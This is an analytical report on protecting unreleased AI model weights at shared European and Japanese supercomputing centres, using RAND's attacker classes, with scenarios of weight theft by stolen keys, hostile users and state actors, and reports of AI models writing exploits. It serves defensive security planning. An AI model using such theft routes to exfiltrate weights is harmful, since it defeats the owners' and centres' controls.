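Under LUMI's terms, use is at the user's own risk and LUMI "is not liable for any loss or ...". LUMI also does not guarantee that communications with the machine are completely secure. ABCI's operator accepts liability only for incidents that it caused intentionally. Even then, it pays only for direct, ordinary damage and not for lost profits, which make up most of the value of a model that a company plans to sell.

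If an intruder used a stolen SSH key to copy a company's unreleased 70B model from LUMI, CSC would owe the company nothing under these terms. If an employee had left the key unprotected, the user might owe CSC money, because LUMI's terms forbid this and make users liable for any resulting damage and costs.

Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such exclusions after gross negligence. But the company would have to prove negligence, and the centre would hold most of the evidence. In 2020 the centres themselves could not establish how the intruders had gained root access.

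The corresponding clauses for MareNostrum 5 and the Jülich machines are unconfirmed. EuroHPC's reporting and acknowledgement requirements apply to its AI Factory awards on any machine, but each hosting centre can have its own rules on staff access and liability.

### What companies want, and what the terms provide

In 2024 EuroHPC looked for hosts for "industrial-grade" supercomputers, which it would buy together with private partners. EuroHPC JU (2024) defines these as at least mid-range machines "specifically designed with security, confidentiality" and similar requirements in mind. This suggests that EuroHPC did not think its research machines fully met companies' needs. A survey of companies would be more direct evidence, but any firm with a valuable model would probably have the wishes listed in the table.

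| What a company may want | LUMI, February 2026 | ABCI, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To own the model | Yes | Yes, unless staff helped create it |
| To keep results secret | Only by agreement | Yes |
| To hide the project | LUMI may publish its name, description and usage | No clause lets the operator publish the project's description |
| To keep staff out of its files | No | Yes, with exceptions |
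| To reserve nodes for months | Not covered by the general terms | Yes, under a separate contract |
| Compensation for outages | None | Extra points in some cases, after long outages |
| Compensation for a theft | None | Only if the operator caused it intentionally |
| Notice before the terms change | Two weeks | 30 days |

Dedicated nodes are the wish that ABCI meets best, and it charges for them. On the price list that applied until March 2025, reserving a node with eight GPUs cost 270 points a day, according to ABCI. That is 50% more than running jobs on the same node for 24 hours without a reservation. ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) offered a 15% discount to developers of "frontier" models who reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days. If a point still costs 220 yen, the smallest such reservation comes to

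32 nodes × 90 days × 229.5 points × 220 yen ≈ 145 million yen.

This buys about 553,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Apertus 70B used. In January, ABCI was still considering whether to compensate these customers for outages, but it had ruled out compensation if it has to limit the machine's power. A company with reserved nodes also still uses shared login nodes and storage, unless ABCI separates those too, which is unconfirmed.

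### Why some companies go elsewhere

Companies can develop a model on these machines but generally can't use them to run a commercial service. ABCI can be used only for research, development, evaluation, and training people to do that work. LUMI is for research and innovation unless the user has agreed on another purpose in advance. A company that wants to sell access to its model must therefore copy the weights to another provider. It may prefer to train the model with that provider from the start, so that it has to protect the weights in only one place.

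Planning is also harder, because LUMI takes back part of a project's unused time at the halfway point and can change or end any service at any time. A start-up that spent its first months cleaning data could lose hours it had counted on. Commercial clouds usually promise a minimum level of availability and give customers credit when they miss it. But their standard contracts tend to limit liability and exclude lost profits, so they would not usually cover a company's losses if its model were stolen. A large customer has more chance of negotiating better terms with a cloud provider.

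A policy brief from the think tank interface argues that the AI Factories mainly provide general-purpose infrastructure and do not engage deeply with regional strengths. According to the brief, those in smaller, less technologically advanced regions may struggle to attract companies, and weak links with the private sector could limit the programme's contribution to innovation.

### Should public machines produce public models?

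Taxpayers paid for these supercomputers, which is a strong argument for letting them use what the machines produce. A published model can serve schools, rival firms and researchers working on small languages that no company would find profitable. LUMI's default rule reflects this view, as does the old arrangement that gave companies free computing time in return for publishing.

The main argument against requiring start-ups to publish their models is that larger competitors could then sell those models more cheaply. Such a rule would keep away many of the firms that the EU wants to help, and they would train on American clouds instead. Without it, the public would still benefit from a successful European company through jobs and taxes, though less directly and less certainly than from a model it can download.

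The argument for publishing is weakest when a company pays the market price, because it is then an ordinary customer, except that it takes up time scientists could have used. The argument is strongest for the AI Factories, where a start-up can receive tens of thousands of GPU-hours for free and, if its agreement allows it, keep the model. One possible compromise is to charge more for secrecy, as Kyushu does in its fee list. EuroHPC could also let start-ups keep their weights private for a year or two before releasing them, which would limit how long the centre has to protect each model.

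## Which attackers could these centres stop?

Judging by its published rules, a shared supercomputer like LUMI can probably stop amateurs. Criminals with a stolen key can get in through some projects. A hostile user or a foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of copying an unreleased model. This judgement uses a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up for AI companies.

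### RAND's five attackers

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect the weights of the most capable models. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop the matching class and all weaker ones.

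*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the methods behind AI models and kept its five attacker classes unchanged.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget up to | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
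| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders have much less money than a syndicate, but they already have access. The same state can belong to either of the last two classes, standard operations or top-priority ones, depending on how badly it wants the model. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones.

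### What each level requires

SL1 is ordinary good practice. Accounts with sensitive access need a second login factor, staff install updates within two weeks (or a month in difficult cases), and a log records who opened the weights.

At SL2, the organisation encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys in a separate system. People use a hardware security key to confirm access to the weights, and outsiders test the defences by attacking them. RAND also rules out letting weights become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", and a checkpoint on Lustre fits that description.

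SL3 rules out storing weights on machines shared with other organisations. Even authorised users must not be able to copy the weights freely. They work either through software that limits its output or on a network with no outside connection. RAND suggests limiting direct access on such a network to 50 people and the right to make copies to 20.

Some of RAND's numbers assume much larger models than the national ones. It suggests, for example, that up to 50 accounts could each take 1 GB of output a month from a system holding the weights. A 70B model squeezed to 4 bits per weight, which still works reasonably well, takes up 35 GB. One dishonest researcher would need almost three years to copy it, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need

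35 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 0.7 months,

or about three weeks. A national model would therefore need a tighter quota.

SL4 adds confidential computing, four independent layers of defence, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for models in public use, a network completely cut off from the outside world. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since worked on turning it into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

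RAND did not intend its lists of controls as a standard. A centre that lacks one of them might stop the same attacker another way. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 controls would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The AI companies that RAND wrote for also need to improve their security. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Companies do not publish their levels, so this is one person's estimate.

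### LUMI against the scale

LUMI publishes a list of its security measures, which makes it the easiest shared centre to compare with RAND's security levels. The table covers some of RAND's controls and is based on documents, not an audit. "Partly documented" means that LUMI's rules cover only some users or only part of the control. "Not public" means that the documents don't mention the control, though LUMI may have it. "Absent" means that the documents show that LUMI lacks it.

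| Level | RAND's control | What is known about LUMI | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Second login factor | Only for EuroHPC projects since April 2026 | Partly documented |
| SL1 | Updates within two weeks, or a month | Regular patches, but no deadline | Partly documented |
| SL1 | Fewest necessary rights | Access by role for staff and by project for users | Documented |
| SL1 | Firewall | Login nodes accept only SSH and encrypted web traffic | Documented |
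| SL1 | Record of who opened the weights | None mentioned | Not public |
| SL1 | Basic incident response | Defined process, with a review afterwards | Documented |
| SL2 | Encrypted storage, with separate keys | Project files are unencrypted | Absent |
| SL2 | Weights never cross unencrypted links | Only users' own transfers are encrypted | Partly documented |
| SL2 | Hardware key to reach the weights | None mentioned | Not public |
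| SL2 | Log that nobody can edit | None mentioned | Not public |
| SL2 | Attack tests by outsiders | External audits, contents unknown | Partly documented |
| SL3 | Machine not shared with other organisations | Thousands of users from many organisations | Absent |
| SL3 | Authorised users cannot copy weights | Project members can copy them | Absent |
| SL3 | Programme against insiders | Divided duties for administrators | Partly documented |
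| SL3 | Decoys that expose intruders | None mentioned | Not public |

LUMI comes close to SL1. The clearest gap is that not every user needs a second factor to log in, which LUMI could fix by extending the EuroHPC login to everyone. SL2 would take more work, because it requires production systems to install security updates within 21 days, and LUMI was still running GPU software older than AMD's LeftoverLocals fix almost two years after the vulnerability was disclosed. SL3 conflicts with the purpose of a shared machine.

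RAND also assumes that one organisation controls both the model and the computers. When the computers are shared, only the centre can patch the kernel or keep a log that users can't edit, but a model team can encrypt its old checkpoints and require its own members to use hardware-protected SSH keys. A team could therefore reach a higher security level for its finished weights than the centre offers by default, though not for the checkpoint it is still training from.

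### A criminal with one stolen key

Suppose a model developer on one of LUMI's national projects installs a malicious package on a laptop, and the package sends the developer's private SSH key to a criminal. If the key has no passphrase, the criminal can log in as the developer, look through the project's directories and download the latest checkpoint. An opportunistic professional could easily do this, because it requires no software flaw or root access.

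Alps and LUMI's newer EuroHPC projects use short-lived credentials, so the stolen key would be useless there on its own. Where ordinary keys still work, an alert about a login from an unfamiliar network could reveal the thief, but someone would have to respond before the download ends to stop the theft.

Simple attacks like this are likely to be the most common. Experts asked by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about ways of stealing AI methods judged that even amateurs could feasibly use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software packages, because such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. The experts were rating the theft of know-how rather than model weights, but a stolen key can give access to both.

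### A hostile user with a valid account

RAND classes insiders as SL3 attackers rather than SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. A shared supercomputer has unusually many partial insiders, because thousands of users with no right to the model can run their own programs on the machine. An outsider attacking a company would have to break in before they could do that.

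A hostile member of the model's project can copy the checkpoint unless the team has restricted access to its directory. An unusual copy would show up in a log of file access, but a copy by a member who regularly moves checkpoints would not stand out.

A user from another project has to find a file with careless permissions or become root. The centre can block the first route by locking directories at the project level. Becoming root requires a flaw like Copy Fail, so stopping the attacker depends on how quickly the centre patches the flaw or closes its login nodes, as Heidelberg did within a day.

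Staff or the model team could catch both kinds of user by leaving a fake checkpoint where nobody has a reason to look and raising an alarm whenever someone opens it. This needs file access logging but no new hardware, and would produce few false alarms.

### A state service with an unknown flaw

A state service could start with a stolen login or a student it has placed in a research group. It would use a flaw that nobody else knows about to become root on a login node, take on the developer's identity and read the checkpoint from the shared file system. It could then copy the file out over several weeks and delete the local traces.

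None of LUMI's published measures would reliably stop this theft. Encryption could protect a finished model but not a checkpoint in use. The most realistic hope is to discover the theft afterwards from logs kept outside the machine, as Isambard-AI's are.

The centres may discover an intrusion too late for the discovery to matter. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of top state operations.

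It is less clear whether a state would attack a centre for a model's weights. It can reuse a flaw in Linux for many operations, so one more target takes little extra effort, but each use risks exposing the flaw. An intelligence service that wanted a national model due for release in three months could wait. It may be more interested in other users' research, as the weapons simulations in the Tianjin samples suggest, and the weights would then be a by-product.

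Espionage is common against European public bodies. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* counts at least 174 groups active against EU institutions and the organisations around them, up from 110 a year earlier. Espionage and preparation for later attacks made up 38% of the recorded activity, and cybercrime 30%.

### Attackers with AI

RAND based its attacker classes on the assumption that skill is scarce and expensive. AI systems are making it less so, so a lone criminal may soon be able to do what used to take a team, and attacks that use unknown flaws may no longer come mainly from states and rich gangs. RAND warned that its estimates of what each class could do might change substantially.

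CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* gives figures on how quickly AI models have improved at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them decades old. In the company's own test on the Firefox browser, the model wrote working exploits 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor had succeeded twice. On CVE-Bench, a set of real critical flaws, the best AI agents at first scored 13%, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% in its own test of one of its models.

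Some criminals already use AI to write their software. FunkSec, a ransomware gang with apparently limited technical skill, generated much of its software with AI and was briefly the most prolific ransomware group in the world.

Attackers also exploit new flaws faster than they used to. In 2018 they took an average of 63 days after a flaw was disclosed. Google's 2026 estimate is minus seven days, meaning that on average attacks begin a week before a fix exists. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they had exploited secretly for months could pull it down. Even so, a 21-day deadline for updates looks slow, and centres often take longer than that to update a supercomputer.

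### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after Politico reported it. A spokesman described it as an "AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution.

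At that briefing the spokesman said there was no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. Four days later the Commission announced that the names and email addresses of people using EU Academy, its public training site, had leaked, according to Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The two statements concern different people, but the change shows that early assurances are provisional.

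Politico identified the tool as ARTEX, a Chinese program that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems, but the Commission has not confirmed this. The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). ARTEX's original download page disappeared in October, but copies are still available.

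Investigators suspect that Chinese hackers attacked the EU Academy platform to test how far they could get, according to a Euronews report relayed by Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην πλατφόρμα EU Academy*. The origin of the tool, ARTEX, is weak evidence for this because anyone can download it, and the Commission has not named anyone. It is unclear how much of the attack the AI carried out, or whether it found any previously unknown flaws. No supercomputing centre has reported an attack with ARTEX, but the centres' login nodes and web portals can also be reached from the internet.

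### What defenders gain from the same tools

CERT-EU argues that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and that each repaired flaw is gone for good. It built AI agents from publicly available models, and they found exploitable flaws in working applications and proposed repairs. CERT-EU reported the flaws to the maintainers. Intruders still got into the European Commission's systems, even though, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*, CERT-EU and ENISA had been using AI to search EU systems for weaknesses in the months before late November.

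A supercomputing centre could run the same kind of test cheaply by giving an AI agent an ordinary user account on a small copy of the machine and asking it to reach another project's files. This would find carelessly set permissions and known flaws, the two openings a hostile user is most likely to use. The agent would need close supervision, and staff would have to check its findings, since these tools also report flaws that do not exist.

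AI helps a centre less with software that the centre does not write. Linux, Lustre and the GPU drivers come from others, so a centre that finds a flaw in them has to report it, wait for a fix and test it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it that day. Better tools should eventually leave these programs with fewer flaws, but until then a small centre that updates slowly probably loses more from AI than it gains. It can reduce the risk by preparing to close its login nodes within hours, which doesn't require a fix from anyone else.

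## Would a dedicated national AI cluster be safer?

A cluster that served one model developer would probably be safer than a shared supercomputer, but only if its staff were as good as a national centre's. The EU is not planning such clusters. Many organisations will use each of the AI Factories and gigafactories it is building for AI work, so a developer training a model there would still share the machine with strangers.

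### Three things called dedicated

Some supercomputers are dedicated to AI but shared by many users. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GPUs. The British government paid for it after a 2023 review found that the country lacked supercomputers suited to AI, and the University of Bristol runs it, according to Alam and colleagues. University researchers share it with the government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models. Its number of account holders is unconfirmed. Japan's ABCI 3.0 and the EU's AI Factories are also shared. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion.

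A customer can also reserve part of a shared machine. ABCI's discounted blocks for frontier-model developers start at 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs. AIST still owns and runs the nodes, but only that customer's jobs run on them. Staff in Bristol have set nodes aside to test a model-hosting service for the AI Security Institute. Many users query one model through a single address, and the model runs apart from other work. Watson and colleagues present this as a basis for further development, not a finished service.

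Finally, a cluster can serve a single developer, as at large AI companies. None of the national models described earlier was trained on such a cluster, so the case for a national one rests on reasoning rather than a record of fewer break-ins.

| | Built for AI but shared | Reserved block | One developer's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Many projects | One team on the nodes, but often everyone on the login nodes and storage | The developer's staff |
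| Administrators | The centre's | The centre's | The developer's own, or a contractor's |
| Software | Whatever users bring | Whatever the team brings | An approved list, if the developer enforces one |
| Internet access | Many projects want it | The centre could close it for the block | The developer can close it |
| Urgent patches | Interrupt everyone | Easy on the reserved nodes, harder on shared parts | The developer decides |
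| Security staff | Public funders and paying users share the cost | Part of the price | The developer pays for all of them |

### What fewer accounts would change

Suppose a shared machine has 4,000 users, 40 of whom develop the model, and thieves steal one account in 1,000 each year. The chance that they steal at least one developer's account in a year is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4%.

A separate cluster would not change that figure, since the same 40 people would log in to it. But on the shared machine, there would also be a 98% chance that thieves stole at least one of the other 3,960 accounts. They could then read the model's files if they gained root access. If there were a 10% chance that a flaw allowing this was open when they got in, the total risk on the shared machine would be about 13%.

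In this illustration, which uses invented inputs, a separate cluster removes most of the risk because most of it comes from strangers' accounts. The advantage disappears if the separate cluster's login rules are so weak that each developer's account is about three and a half times as easy to steal as on the shared one.

The developers would probably keep accounts on other supercomputers too. In 2020 the intruders used researchers' keys to move from one centre to the next, and they could have tried the same with a dedicated cluster listed in a developer's SSH files. A dedicated cluster would need login credentials that its users keep nowhere else.

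RAND is the clearest advocate of separation, as its third security level rules out keeping weights on machines shared with other organisations. An organisation with 40 users can check each person's background, limit who may copy files, ask about any unusual login and approve every package before anyone installs it. A shared centre cannot do that for thousands of people with different needs.

### Who would run it?

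Schuppli and colleagues, who work at the Swiss centre CSCS, argue that shared supercomputing centres are in a unique position to support AI work because they offer a well-run environment as well as computing power. CSCS runs the national weather forecast, so its staff have experience with work that cannot be allowed to fail. They also think it helps security that their scientific users' goals generally match the centre's own. They are defending their own kind of institution, but they acknowledge that public centres have tighter resources than the leading commercial ones.

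The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme that includes Apertus, uses the shared Alps supercomputer instead of building its own machine.

A small team would find it hard to match this experience. Watching a cluster around the clock with one person on duty takes

168 hours a week ÷ 37.5 hours per person ≈ 4.5 people,

before holidays and illness. A shared centre can spread that cost over thousands of users, while a single developer would have to pay for all of it. The usual answer is to hire an outside company, as Bristol did.

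Isambard-AI is evidence that a small team can do well with a new machine. According to Alam and colleagues, the Bristol team designed and built its login and monitoring system in under six months, helped by having few older systems to maintain. The team planned for about 20 administrators, each with a hardware security key. People outside the team can disconnect a single user or shut down the login service without waiting for the team.

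However, the team relied on the European research networks' login service and on the university's central IT department, which manages the software that forwards its logs. In 2024 the team still found its division of the system into zones confusing in places and expected problems as the system grew. An independent assessment against the British government's cybersecurity framework was still to come, and it is unconfirmed whether Isambard-AI has passed one since.

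A new cluster would also become outdated. Bath's Balena and South Africa's Lengau both ran for years on ageing systems. A national centre expects to replace its machines, but a model programme with a five-year grant may have no money for upgrades in year six, when its weights may still need protecting.

### Taking the machine down

When a serious flaw becomes public, a developer with its own cluster can stop training immediately. A run that saved a checkpoint every 24 minutes, as Apertus did, would lose less than half an hour of work. LUMI, a shared system, would have to either wait up to two days for GPU jobs to finish or cancel its users' jobs.

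If 4,096 GPUs stood idle for a day during patching, the developer would still lose about 98,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6% of the Apertus run. A team in a hurry to release its model might put off the patch, with nobody outside the team to insist on it. Its staff would also have to test each new kernel before using it, though with one training program instead of hundreds of scientific codes.

Bristol has reduced the problem for the part of its system most exposed to the internet. Users connect through several identical relay computers, which staff can update one at a time, as with the front-end computers of Bath's new machine. Any shared centre could copy this, but it does not help with a flaw on the login nodes behind the relays, where users run their own programs.

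### Strict rules are easier for one team

*Report on the meeting with the EuroHPC Federation Platform, and perspectives*, by Boccali and Girone, compares particle physicists' attempts to run the same software on LUMI and on Barcelona's machines. The compute nodes could fetch files themselves on LUMI but not in Barcelona, where the physicists had to develop tunnels and oversized containers and set up a special service to deliver data in advance. This took so much staff time that they could not have repeated it for every centre. The report calls a ban on outside connections "very close to a 'no-go'".

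They expect AI to help them, because centres that promise to host AI projects will have to let in training data from outside. If they are right, turning a supercomputer into an AI Factory may make it more open to the internet, when a team with secret weights wants it less open. A single developer, by contrast, could load its text once, close the connection and train for three months.

A shared centre can still make it easier to work without the internet. CSCS is building a separate service alongside Alps where teams can run their own tools, such as programs that chart a training run. A team that used it would not need to send its charts to an outside company.

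### What separation costs

To repeat the Apertus 70B run in about three months, a cluster would need

6,000,000 ÷ (90 days × 24 hours) ≈ 2,800 GPUs

working without a break. If the developer trained one such model a year, most of the cluster would be free for the other nine months. The team would use some of that time for experiments and smaller models, but on a shared machine other researchers would fill the rest.

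Public prices give a rough idea of what a reservation would cost instead. At ABCI's discounted rate, as calculated earlier, 6 million GPU-hours would cost about 1.6 billion yen, very roughly 10 million US dollars. ABCI is a public machine, so the price may not cover its full cost. Buying hardware is a much larger commitment. The average investment in an AI Factory is

€2.6 billion ÷ 19 ≈ €137 million,

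though the individual sums probably vary a lot.

Improving the existing machines is much cheaper. Boccali and Girone put the grant for the EuroHPC Federation Platform, which brings short-lived credentials to European supercomputers, at €20 million. That is about a seventh of the cost of the average AI Factory, and the grant also covers shared software and project management. But the platform cannot force anything on the centres, which still decide whether to require a second factor and whether to open their networks. EuroHPC pays about half the cost of most of these machines, so it could make stricter logins a condition of future funding.

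### The gigafactories

The EU's next step is AI gigafactories, which are meant to train the largest models because the EU expects most AI Factories to handle mainly mid-sized ones. Their legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which amends EuroHPC's founding regulation. The larger gigafactories must eventually have at least four times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory has now, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

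The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion of private investment. Each gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), which is about 30 times the average for an AI Factory. Public authorities commit to buying computing time once a gigafactory opens, rather than paying for construction in advance, and the EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The private consortium pays all the running costs, which would include security staff, so it will have to decide how many to hire while also making the site profitable.

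The regulation does mention security. It defines a gigafactory as having "dedicated secure cloud user access environments", and "security and trustworthiness" count towards one of the six technical criteria for choosing a consortium. But its detailed provisions are mostly about who controls the site:

- The company that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU, and owners in the EU must control it.
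- EuroHPC must limit participation by organisations from outside the participating countries when the EU's security is at stake.
- A public body must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU customer that might raise security concerns.
- The consortium has to consider the security of its supply chain when it chooses suppliers.

The article on gigafactories sets no rules on two-factor authentication, separating customers' files or protecting model weights, though each site's hosting agreement could add them. The regulation reserves computing time for EU-funded research projects to guarantee them access, not to isolate them from other customers.

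A gigafactory would also have many users, because small firms, researchers and public bodies would share it with large commercial customers. The operator would offer them more than bare computers. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* lists cloud software, development tools and hosted models among the possible services. Each service would make the site more useful but also give an intruder another program to attack.

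It will take years to find out how well this works. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks before then, nobody had submitted one, according to sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), though bidders for contracts this large often wait until the last days. The deadline for the larger sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. The deadline for the smaller sites is now 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said member states had asked for time to arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*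 (2026). Operators have up to 18 months after signing to open, so the first site may not open until 2028.

### A foreign company in the building

A government could avoid the shortage of skilled staff by renting a cluster from a large commercial cloud provider, which probably has more security experts than any academic centre. But the provider's administrators would then be able to access the model's weights, and the provider may be based in another country and have to obey that country's laws. For a government, this may be a worse risk than a criminal with a stolen key.

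The same issue has come up with the gigafactories. In March 2026, before the call opened, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, urged EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a large non-European cloud provider had a dominant or controlling position. The published call lets such providers join a consortium or be customers if they meet conditions on EU control, security and jurisdiction, as Creatives Unite explains.

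Open Future points to a gap in the tender's rules for customers. Large global cloud companies can buy capacity to help make a site viable, and their own services there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". A national model team that rented computing time from one of them could use a European gigafactory and still depend on a foreign company. Open Future is concerned with industrial policy rather than espionage, but a team with secret weights should ask which company's staff will run its nodes.

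Publicly owned machines can depend on foreign companies too. Isambard-AI's login system runs in a public cloud and uses services from the American companies Amazon and Cloudflare. That system includes the server that signs users' SSH certificates, so Bristol has to trust its cloud provider even though the GPUs and storage are in its own buildings.

### One target or several

A country that put all its models on one well-protected cluster could concentrate its best security staff there. But an intruder who gained root access to that cluster could copy every model at once. A state that would not use a valuable undisclosed software flaw to steal one Icelandic or Latvian model might use it to steal twenty models and their training data.

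Spreading one project over several machines does not protect it, because a thief then needs to break into only the least secure one. If OpenEuroLLM kept the same checkpoint on all four of its machines, the strictest centre's rules would do little to protect that checkpoint. It is safer to spread different models across the machines and keep each on only one, but then a team must accept whatever free time that machine has.
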